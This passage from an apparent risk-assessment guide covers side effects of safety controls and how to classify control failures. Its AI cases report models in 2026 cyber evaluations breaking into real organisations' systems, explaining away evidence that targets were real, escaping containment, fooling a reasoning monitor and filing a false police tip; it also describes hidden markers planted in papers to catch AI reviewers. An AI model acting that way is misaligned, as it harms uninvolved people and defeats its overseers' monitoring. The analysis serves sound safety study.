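A reorganisation can have the same effect. After the attacks of 2001, the US government moved its disaster response agency, FEMA, into a new department that concentrated on terrorism. IRGC reports that the department redirected some of FEMA's money. Before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, 15 to 20 per cent of FEMA's posts were vacant, and the agency could not respond effectively to the storm. Someone assessing only the defences against terrorism would have had no reason to look at hurricanes.

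The extra harm belongs in the new control's *g*. It will also appear as a higher *q* for the older control, so an assessor who adds up the residual risk from both must count it only once.

### Alarms that people stop answering

Staff can tire of false alarms, as households do with smoke alarms. They respond more slowly or turn the volume down, and may then fail to react in time to a real emergency.

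Even an accurate alarm can have this effect if the precursor is rare. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks and a patient is in danger during 10 of them. The monitor detects nearly all of these but raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the other 9,990 checks. It will raise about 100 false alarms and 10 real ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms will be false. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more emergencies.

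For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 of the alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm, and 89 per cent were false.

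These counts don't show how the alarms affected the staff. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. The more unnecessary alarms there had been in the previous two hours, the longer the nurses took to respond to the next one. The nurses may have been slower partly because they were busier at those times, and the study didn't measure whether any child came to harm. Still, it supports the view that unnecessary alarms make necessary ones less useful.

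A heart monitor's own missed alarms count towards its *q*, by the rule used for smoke alarms. Harm from slower responses to other devices, such as a breathing machine, counts towards the monitor's *g*.

### Taking more risk because of protection

People who feel protected may take more risk, which is called *risk compensation*. This can happen only if they notice the protection and have something to gain from being less careful. A driver with better brakes, for example, might drive faster and follow other cars more closely to arrive sooner, losing some of the safety the brakes provide.

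In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths. His conclusion remains controversial.

A study of taxis in Munich found stronger evidence of changed behaviour. It compared cars that had anti-lock brakes with otherwise identical cars that did not. As the psychologist Gerald Wilde recounts in *Target Risk* (1994), the cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents over three years. Observers found that the drivers of these cars took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

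Other research has found little or no compensation. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared US states as they introduced seat belt laws. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Deaths fell inside cars, with no significant increase outside them. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of cyclists. Eighteen found no link between wearing a helmet and riding more dangerously, three had mixed results, and the two that supported risk compensation came from the same laboratory. Many of the studies compared people who chose to wear a helmet with people who didn't. Cautious people may be more likely to wear one, so these comparisons could hide a small amount of compensation.

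The results may differ because the controls differ. In *Risky Business* (2000), Hedlund suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, and they have a reason and the freedom to behave differently. Taxi drivers feel their brakes on every trip and can earn more by hurrying, whereas people notice a seat belt less once they are used to it. This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply after seeing the results than before.

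An assessor can at least calculate how much compensation would cancel a control's benefit. Suppose a control prevents a share *e* of the injuries in each crash, and drivers respond by having a share *r* more crashes. Their injuries change by a factor of

(1 + *r*)(1 − *e*)

and the control still helps them if *r* is less than *e*/(1 − *e*). If *e* is 0.4, crashes would have to rise by 67 per cent to cancel the benefit. If *e* is only 0.05, a rise of just over 5 per cent would be enough. Risk compensation is therefore a poor reason to reject a highly effective control, but it could easily make a weak one useless.

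Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes raises pedestrians' injuries. If *e* is 0.4 and drivers have 20 per cent more crashes of every kind, drivers' injuries fall by 28 per cent and pedestrians' injuries rise by 20 per cent. An assessor who looks only at the people wearing the seat belts will miss the rise. Measuring behaviour such as speed before and after introducing the control is better than deducting a standard allowance for carelessness.

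### Risks that move and warning signs that disappear

When a control makes an activity more expensive or difficult, people may switch to another that has its own risks. If the assessor measures only the original activity, the control will seem to have removed the risk when it has shifted it to the other activity. IRGC suggests that efforts to avoid the risks of nuclear power may have strengthened the business case for coal-fired power stations, which pollute the air. That pollution may affect people who live far from any proposed nuclear plant.

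A control can also suppress the symptoms of a problem while it gets worse. The people in charge see nothing unusual until the control reaches its limit, and then they have little time to act. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the crew didn't realise how much correction the aircraft needed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control. US investigators thought the crew had relied too much on the autopilot.

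Similarly, training an AI model against a monitor can make its misconduct harder to see. For any control, the assessor should keep at least one measure of the underlying problem that the control doesn't affect, such as the engine instruments on the 747, which still showed the loss of power.

### Searching for side effects

An assessor can begin by listing everything the control adds. The table lists these additions for CrowdStrike's software and for the code review described earlier, in which engineers check an AI agent's changes.

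| What the control adds | Security software | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A driver in the core of the operating system, and frequent updates | A queue of changes waiting for approval |
| Access rights | The supplier can change how the software behaves on every customer's machines | Reviewers can read and block other teams' code |
| Workload | IT staff must repair machines after a bad update | Each engineer may have to review up to 15 changes a day |
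| Incentives | Customers may spend less on other defences | Developers may split large changes to stay under the 400-line limit |

For the access rights, the assessor can ask what would happen if the person with the new power made a mistake, were absent or meant to do harm. Asking this about the "lock" switch in a cockpit would have raised the possibility of a dangerous pilot. For the workload, the assessor can ask what the same people will stop doing to make time for the new work.

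The next step is to find out who or what now depends on the control. Hospitals and airlines had come to depend on CrowdStrike's testing, although most had probably never examined it. Developers may test their own code less thoroughly if they know someone will review it. This dependence tends to grow, so an assessment made on the first day may be wrong a year later. The assessor can ask each group what they would do differently if the control were removed. If a developer would go back to running a set of tests, the review has replaced those tests.

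The assessor then analyses the whole system, with the control in place, as if it were new. Amending the old analysis is not enough, because its purpose was to find how the original precursors lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues set aside failure mode and effects analysis, a common method that lists the ways each component can fail, because it is less suited to harms that arise from interactions between components. STPA, described earlier, is a better choice. Using its four questions on the command "lock the door", the assessor would ask when locking is unsafe, when failing to lock is unsafe, and what happens if the lock stays on too long.

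A fix for a control's side effect is also a control, so it needs the same search for new risks. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent measure. If one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. BEA thought that the attendant could open the door in an emergency, and that having someone else there might deter a suicidal pilot. But the measure also let another person into the cockpit, and some pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them. The National reported that Germany's pilots' union thought the new risks outweighed any benefit.

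The agency's task force replied that many airlines already used the rule and that it knew of no incident where the rule had caused trouble. This was some reassurance about common problems, such as attendants touching the controls by accident, but much weaker evidence about an attack by a member of the cabin crew, which would be so rare that years without one would prove little. German airlines abandoned the rule in 2017.

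### The net-effect test

To decide whether to keep a control that has a side effect, the assessor uses the *net-effect test*, which compares the harm the control removes with the harm it adds. For a single precursor, as before, the control passes if *fk*(1 − *q*) is greater than *g*. If the harms differ in severity, the assessor weights them. If there are several precursors or side effects, the assessor adds up the weighted harms on each side.

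The weights given to different harms can decide whether a control passes the test. The landlord's smoke alarms prevented 44.1 harms a year and caused one fall. Suppose another landlord has just as many alarms and falls but only one smoky fire a year, with 90 per cent of such fires within coverage and *q* still 0.02. The alarms now prevent about 0.88 harms a year and still cause one fall. They fail the test if a fall counts as much as an injury by fire, but pass it easily if a fall counts one tenth as much.

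In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener call comparisons of this kind *risk–risk trade-offs*. They classify new risks by whether they cause the same kind of harm as the original risk and whether they affect the same people.

| | Falls on the same people | Falls on other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: parents avoid flying with a baby and have a car crash instead | Risk transfer: drivers with better brakes hit more pedestrians |
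| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: a drug controls psychosis but damages the blood | Risk transformation: a town avoids a nuclear plant, and people elsewhere breathe coal smoke |

The example in the top left comes from a real proposal. US officials considered requiring safety seats on planes for babies, who can fly on a parent's lap. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. But parents would have to pay for an extra seat, so some would drive instead, which is more dangerous. They calculated that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of families switched to driving.

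This break-even method is useful when nobody can estimate *g* directly. The assessor works out how large the side effect would have to be to cancel the benefit, then judges whether it could plausibly be that large. Here the decision depends on how many families would drive, which researchers can investigate by studying how people responded to past fare increases.

BEA had to make a similar comparison for the cockpit door, without figures. It considered several designs that would let a pilot back in, including a fingerprint reader and a key that the departing pilot would carry. It recommended none of them because it judged attacks from outside the cockpit to be the greater threat. That judgement is easy to defend, since the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about 20 times as many as flight 9525. But nobody knows how many attacks the doors have prevented, because airport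 screening and passengers who fight back may account for some of the decline in hijackings.

BEA's argument is less convincing against another design it considered, which would move the reinforced door behind the front toilet so that pilots never had to leave the secure area. This would not obviously make an attack easier. BEA objected to such changes partly because they would add cost with little security benefit, and this one would also take a toilet away from passengers. But the point of moving the door would have been to protect against a dangerous pilot, so BEA should have counted that benefit too. An assessor should compare the existing control with each practical alternative, not only with having no control, because a different version may work better.

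### When a net gain is unfair

The net-effect test adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. A control that prevents ten injuries among its users and causes two among their neighbours passes, but the neighbours gain nothing and may never have agreed to it. IRGC therefore lists both equity and efficiency as things to analyse before choosing a policy.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records on how researchers and journals use AI to write and review papers. To prevent misuse, many journals and conferences restrict such use, and some run software that tries to detect AI-written text. The survey found that these safeguards can move errors, work and risk from one group to another.

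The detectors sometimes flag honest work, and may do so more often when the writer's first language isn't English. Suppose a conference receives 6,000 honest papers from native English speakers and 3,000 from other authors. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second (invented rates), it flags 60 papers by native speakers and 180 by the others. The overall error rate is only 2.7 per cent, but the second group wrote a third of the honest papers and receives three quarters of the false flags. An assessor should therefore estimate *g* separately for each group named in the "others affected" field of the control record.

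The number of accusations can also depend heavily on how much text is analysed at a time. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 papers submitted to a section of the NeurIPS conference in 2026. A detector that judged each paper as a whole gave 28.2 per cent of them the highest AI score. When the organisers analysed the text in passages of 100 words, the share they could flag with high confidence fell to 12.7 per cent, a difference of about 150 papers.

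An AI-text detector that saves reviewers time may create work for editors, because somebody has to check the flagged papers and hear appeals. If staff send unpublished papers to an outside AI service, they also put the authors' confidentiality at risk. People determined to break the rules can paraphrase AI-written text until the detector misses it. Wang and colleagues warn that a safeguard may continue to burden ordinary users after more sophisticated users have learned to avoid it.

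The survey, itself a preprint, doesn't establish how large these shifts are in practice. Much of its evidence comes from controlled experiments and a small number of computer science conferences, and few studies have tracked what people did after a real rule took effect. It gives organisations reasonable grounds to measure the burdens, but it doesn't show that the safeguards do more harm than good.

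Changing the control can sometimes reduce the unfairness. One method hides an instruction in a paper so that an AI model asked to review it will insert an unusual phrase or citation. In tests that Wang and colleagues cite, the planted citations appeared in an average of 98.6 per cent of AI-written reviews. In 2026, the ICML conference used hidden markers to find reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, and people checked the results by hand before imposing penalties. The method covers fewer kinds of misuse than a general detector, and reviewers who know about it may learn to remove the markers. But it ignores writing style, so it is much less likely to accuse someone for writing in a second language.

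If the control cannot be redesigned, the organisation can protect or compensate the people who bear the new risk, for example by allowing a quick appeal before any penalty. It should also consult them before introducing the control, because they are often the first to notice a side effect and have more reason than anyone else to report it.

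## Deciding which kind of failure occurred

The searches described so far happen before an accident. After one, the assessor starts from the harm and asks what part each control played in it. The assessor needs a timeline of the event and the control record as it stood that day. If somebody has edited the record since, the assessor should find the earlier version, because people are tempted to add a limit that the accident has just made obvious.

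### Three questions about each control

| Question | Answer that identifies the failure | What the assessor must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone responsible for the control know beforehand that it didn't handle this? | Yes: known inability | Find the decision to accept the gap, who made it, and whether it had expired or should have been reopened. If nobody decided anything, find out where the knowledge stopped |
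| Did the control do what people had designed it to do and believed it would do? | No: unexpected failure | Find the cause, look for other controls that share it, and find out why the last test missed it |
| Could the harm have happened without the control? | No: system-generated risk | Repeat the net-effect test with this harm included, and compare the control with the practical alternatives |

The assessor should ask all three questions about every control involved, even after one of them has a clear answer. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update was an unexpected failure, because it didn't do what its designers intended, and also a system-generated risk, because computers without the software could not have crashed that way. An investigator who stopped at the coding error would correct the number of fields but might never ask why so many hospitals and airlines received the update at the same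 time.

A failure of the code review described earlier can also be of two kinds at once. Suppose an AI agent writes a 700-line change that disables a login check. The review covers only changes of up to 400 lines, so a hurried developer submits the change in two halves. Each half looks harmless, two engineers approve them, and an intruder later gets in. The company knew that its review didn't cover a 700-line change, so this was a known inability. But each half was within the limit, and the company believed that reviewers would stop a change like this one, so the review also failed unexpectedly. The review didn't create the risk, because without it the change would have gone in whole and the intruder would still have got in.

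An event with two labels still counts as one harm in the yearly total. Under the earlier rule, it belongs in *g* if the harm would not have happened without the control, and otherwise in the coverage gap or *q*. Often nobody can be sure which is true. If the assessor thinks there was a 70 per cent chance that the harm would have happened anyway, 0.3 of the event belongs in *g* and 0.7 in one of the other two terms.

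Sometimes the answers show that the control did not fail. Nobody knew of a limit, the control worked as intended, and the harm would have happened even without it. The control may have reduced the harm without preventing it, as when an alarm wakes a family but one of them still breathes in smoke. Or the accident may have begun with a precursor that nobody had recorded or claimed to have covered. In that case the fault lies in how the organisation identified its risks, and blaming the nearest control would hide that fault.

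### Who knew, and when

In large organisations, one department often knows something that another doesn't. Suppose the engineers who built an AI model's filter know that the filter works badly in Portuguese. The sales department, unaware of this, sells the model to a Brazilian bank, where a harmful request in Portuguese gets past the filter.

The limit should count as known if anyone whose job included building, running or approving the control knew about it. Otherwise a company could have its known limits classed as unexpected failures by keeping its departments from sharing information. The sales department's ignorance also matters. The company presumably had a procedure for matching products to customers, and that procedure failed unexpectedly. If the assessor recorded only an unexpected failure of the filter, the company might pay for tests of something its engineers already understood,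 and the next salesperson would still not hear about it. Information can also fail to reach senior managers, as when those who approved Challenger's launch did not know that the booster project had waived its own constraint.

Hindsight creates the opposite problem, because a surprise can look known once investigators search the files. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a problem that NASA had not fully resolved. The shuttle had a little over 4,000 parts whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle. If each waiver concerned a different one of these parts, about three in four had a waiver. An investigator who picked one of them at random would probably have found a waiver for it, so a waiver is weak evidence of what anyone understood.

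A stricter test is to accept only evidence that dates from before the event and was specific enough to act on. TEPCO's 2008 estimate passes because it gave a wave height for the Fukushima site, and the company already knew what a wave of that height would do to the electricity supply. A memo warning that "natural hazards may exceed design assumptions" would be too vague. The assessor can also give the old files to a few people who don't know what happened and ask which limits worry them most, although such people may be hard to find after a famous accident.

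Timing also matters when a control stays the same but its surroundings change. Suppose the company replaces the AI agent's model, and the new model makes subtler errors that reviewers tend to miss. The control record requires a new test whenever the model changes. If nobody ran the test, the review failed unexpectedly, for an organisational reason. If the security team ran it, saw reviewers miss 12 of the 50 planted weaknesses and let the reviews continue, the company had a known inability from that day. The same control can therefore have an unexpected failure in March and a known inability in April.

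### Attackers and missing controls

An attacker is a precursor, not another kind of failure, so the assessor asks the same questions about the controls the attacker met. The answers depend on which attackers the control record describes. If a lock was rated only against hand tools, a thief who uses a cutting torch exposes a known inability, while one who opens it with a hairpin exposes an unexpected failure. Attackers can also use a control to cause harm. For example, a rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords creates the risk that an outsider will shut out the whole staff by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

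A control failure is worth classifying even if the attacker gains nothing. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described how outsiders probed its systems in May 2026 and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. They got nothing, and METR treated the incident as a near miss. The accidental exposure was still an unexpected failure of its access controls.

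A control that nobody installed is harder to classify. The AI developer Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic's staff believed the filters covered every chat, this was an unexpected failure, and the assessor should ask why nobody noticed for eleven months. If somebody chose to leave the contractors out, it was a known inability, and there should be a record of who accepted it. If an organisation has never planned or claimed a control, there is no control failure to classify, and the assessor should record an uncontrolled precursor instead.

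### Perrow and the trouble with adding safety devices

Charles Perrow's work on Three Mile Island suggests a reason to doubt the whole exercise. As Dulac and colleagues present his theory, two properties make a system prone to accidents. *Interactive complexity* means its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both, small faults combine and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that people should not build such a system if an accident in it would be extremely serious.

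Adding safety devices gives a system more parts, and so more ways to fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Designers had added the zirconium as an extra safety feature. By the three questions, this was both an unexpected failure and a system-generated risk. Perrow worries that an organisation that sorts its accidents this way will respond to each one by adding another device.

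Some invented numbers show when he would be right. Suppose a plant without safety devices has 16 harms a year, and each device halves the harms that the others let through. Suppose also that every pair of devices interacts in a way that causes *c* harms a year. With *n* devices there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

yearly harm = 16/2ⁿ + *cn*(*n* − 1)/2

If *c* is 0.5, three devices leave 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 harms a year, and four leave 1 + 3 = 4. The fourth device makes the plant more dangerous, even though it works as well as the other three.

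Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's argument about duplicate safety devices compelling, but object that he considered no other way to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the coupling between parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In the invented plant, a redesign that halved *c* to 0.25 would leave 2.75 harms with three devices and 2.5 with four, so the fourth device would again be worth adding. Some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, also work without a complete list of the possible causes of an accident.

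This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures in complex systems defeat themselves. It helps less with estimating *c*, because the interactions that matter most in Perrow's theory are the ones nobody has thought of. When a system is already complicated, the assessor should treat any estimate of *g* as a minimum and ask whether the organisation could remove something before adding another control.

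### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In the argument behind STPA, Leveson objects to the idea of failure itself because an accident can happen without any component failing. Dulac and colleagues add that people can compromise safety by reliably meeting other goals, such as production targets. An investigator who asks what failed may therefore look for a failure that didn't happen, or settle on whichever part was nearest to the damage.

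Here, a control fails when it does not protect people or when it harms them. Two of the three kinds of failure don't require anything to break. TEPCO put its seawater pumps on bases of the permitted height, but the tsunami was higher. The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525 locked exactly as its designers intended. Even an unexpected failure can occur with every component in perfect condition, as when a company trains its staff to follow a bad procedure.

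Leveson's point applies more strongly when two controls conflict. Suppose a building's smoke detector shuts off the ventilation to keep fresh air from feeding a fire, and its carbon monoxide alarm turns the ventilation on to clear the gas. A smouldering fire sets off both. The smoke detector's command arrives last, so the fans stop and the gas poisons somebody, even though both devices worked as intended. The assessor can find the cause by asking whether the poisoning could have happened without the smoke detector, but might not think to ask, since smoke detectors have no obvious connection with poisoning. So after any accident in which every control seems to have worked, it makes sense to ask this question about pairs of controls as well as single ones.

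Some accidents involve no risk control, only ordinary parts of a business that interact in harmful ways. The sorting procedure can't explain those, so an assessor investigating a serious accident will often want to use STPA as well.

### The AI test incidents of 2026

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can carry out cyberattacks so it can choose suitable safeguards. The model attacks a fictional target inside a closed environment, with its usual safeguards against misuse switched off. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models in these tests had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that the test machines were not connected to the internet, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,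 the company that supplied the test environment.

In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful code the model had published. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

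The tests were themselves a control, meant to keep Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model without enough protection. Several other controls were supposed to keep the tests safe, and the kind of failure differs from one control to the next.

| Control | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | System-generated risk | Without them, nobody would have told these models to attack anything |
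| The closed environment | Unexpected failure | Both companies believed it was closed |
| Review of test transcripts | Known inability | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample, so it knew that others went unread |
| The models' training | Unexpected failure, and partly known inability | The models did more harm than Anthropic expected, but it had seen milder versions of the behaviour |

The entry for transcripts comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It explains why the breaches stayed hidden for so long. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches, and put the delay at about three months. Counting the January incident, which Anthropic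 found in August, the longest delay was about seven months.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the search began, a week before it told the public. It also paused higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training. In the August post, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It added software that blocks a model's attempts to leave the environment and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is closed. Testers should also now tell a model not to use the internet. The old instruction said that there was no internet, which gave models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

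Two other incidents looked similar but need different remedies. In the first, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days. OpenAI's environment needed stronger containment, whereas somebody at Anthropic or Irregular needed to check that theirs was closed at all. In the second, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model acted against real people who had no part in the test. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. AISI knew that the environment would not confine the model, so this was a known inability, and safety depended on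 the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. It argued that the models had been told a falsehood and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

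The change came partly from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the test and altered the evidence it saw. Investigators of older accidents had no equivalent, since they could not rerun the night of the Buncefield explosion with a working gauge. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did.

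One model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. The reruns also weakened this evidence, because the model usually continued the attack when the researchers reran it from other points.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models. In one business test, for example, a model justified fixing prices after calling it unethical. The failure was only partly a known inability by the test of specificity. Anthropic knew that its training did not stop models from making excuses, but it had never tested them in a cyber exercise where some signs pointed to a simulation and others to the real world. Its pre-release checks found no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

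In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models correctly said they were in a simulation. It also tested a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its reasoning that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it. Because Anthropic found the new monitors' weakness in a test, it is now a known inability that Anthropic can plan for, rather than a possible unexpected failure.

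Outside researchers have supported the later explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident in simulated replications. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An assessor who accepted the simulation as an excuse would have blamed the test environment and left the models' training alone.

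Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. A METR report of 5 November covered how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the breaches. Most of the published evidence on the four incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic.

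On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One of them doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a small Claude model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had instructions not to log in or share personal information, but none about submitting forms.

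The model doesn't seem to have broken its instructions, and nothing in the account suggests anyone had noticed the omission beforehand. Most likely, nobody had listed "the model submits a real form" as a precursor. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached their crime centre, but they called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

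## Carrying each kind of failure into the next risk assessment

The next risk assessment has to take account of how a control failed, or the organisation will approve the same controls on the same estimates. Each kind of failure changes a different part of the assessment.

| Finding | What the assessor changes in the next round |
|---|---|
| Known inability | Lists the gap as an untreated precursor, with an owner and a review date |
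| Unexpected failure | Revises the estimate of *q*, and looks for the same cause in other controls |
| System-generated risk | Adds a new hazard with its own precursors, and extends the system's boundary to everyone it affects |

### Untreated precursors

People easily forget a gap in coverage between assessments because they recorded it under a control that otherwise works. Listing the gap as a separate precursor makes it harder to miss. For the code review, "an agent runs a damaging command while working" gets its own line, with no control listed beside it until the isolated environment is ready. Its owner and review date come from the acceptance record.

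The line also needs a new estimate in each assessment. The company expected two damaging commands a year. If it has since tripled the number of agents, the same gap would produce about six a year, even though the control hasn't changed.

Sometimes an accident exposes a gap that engineers knew about but nobody had formally accepted. The assessor should then ask those engineers what other gaps they know of, since decision-makers may not have been told about those either.

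### Updating the failure estimate

After an unexpected failure, Bayes' rule combines the assessor's earlier belief about *q* with the new results, weighting each by how much evidence it represents.

Suppose a company believes that its filter misses 1 per cent of the harmful requests it should block, and that this belief is worth about as much as 100 trials. The assessor can write the belief as Beta(1, 99), a probability distribution over the possible values of *q*. The first number acts as a count of failures and the second as a count of successes, so the average is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. In 100 new trials the filter fails twice. The assessor adds the new counts to the old ones:

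Beta(1 + 2, 99 + 98) = Beta(3, 197)

The new average is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. It lies halfway between the old belief and the new result of 2 per cent because each is worth 100 trials. The estimate would have risen only to about 1.1 per cent if the old belief had been worth 1,000 trials, and to about 1.9 per cent if it had been worth 10. The assessor should therefore record the weight before seeing the results, or the control's owner could claim afterwards to have been very confident.

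The range matters as well as the average. Before the trials, the company could be 95 per cent sure that *q* was between 0.03 and 3.7 per cent. Afterwards, the range was 0.3 to 3.6 per cent. The upper end hardly moved, so the company mainly learned that the filter isn't nearly perfect.

The company will probably repair whatever caused the two failures, but the assessor should keep the estimate of 1.5 per cent until the company has tested the repaired filter. The company may want to delete the two failures from the record after the repair. Deleting them but keeping the 98 successes would give Beta(1, 197), with an average of 0.5 per cent, and the filter would appear twice as reliable as it did before it failed.

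The same cause may also be present in other controls, and an assessor who describes the cause more broadly will find more of them. After Buncefield, a search for the same model of switch would have found identical switches at other depots. A search for any control that a test can leave disabled would also have found controls such as valves that technicians close for an inspection and monitoring software that engineers mute during maintenance. Assessors can also search after another organisation's failure, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's.

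### When to replace the model

Adding up counts assumes that *q* has a single, stable value and that the trials are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the assessor needs a different model.

One reason to start again is a change in the control or its surroundings. Suppose code reviewers missed 4 of 50 planted weaknesses with the old AI agent and miss 12 of 50 with the new one. Pooling the tests gives a miss rate of 16 per cent, well below the 24 per cent measured with the new agent. The company uses only the new agent, so the assessor should rely mainly on the new test.

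A very surprising result is another reason to question the model. If Beta(1, 99) described the filter well, the chance of two or more failures in 100 trials was about one in four, so two failures don't cast doubt on the model. The chance of ten or more was about 1 in 1,200. After ten failures the formula would still give an estimate of 5.5 per cent, but the assessor should first find out why the original belief was so wrong.

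Failures may also cluster. Suppose 10 of the 100 requests were in Portuguese, and both failures were among those 10. If language made no difference, the chance of this would be

(10/100) × (9/99) ≈ 0.009

or about 1 in 110. The filter may need separate estimates for Portuguese and for other languages. But an assessor who tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing up the trials would have about a one in six chance of finding a pattern this strong by luck, so the company should run more trials in Portuguese before changing the model.

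If those trials confirm the weakness, it becomes a known inability. The company can repair the filter or declare that it doesn't cover Portuguese. The second option would lower *q* without protecting anyone, because the same harms would then come from the gap in coverage.

### New hazards and a wider boundary

The assessor first records a side effect as part of *g*, but it is hard to act on a single number. In the next round, the assessor treats the side effect as a hazard with its own precursors. For the cockpit door, the hazard is that one pilot locks the other out. Its precursors are that one pilot leaves the cockpit and that the remaining pilot intends harm. Putting a toilet inside the secure area would deal with the first precursor, and better medical checks might help with the second. When the assessor repeats the net-effect test, harm from this hazard still counts against the door.

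The assessor also redraws the system's boundary to include the people the hazard affects. A conference that considered only reviewers and editors when assessing its AI-text detector would have to add authors, then ask how else the detector affects them.

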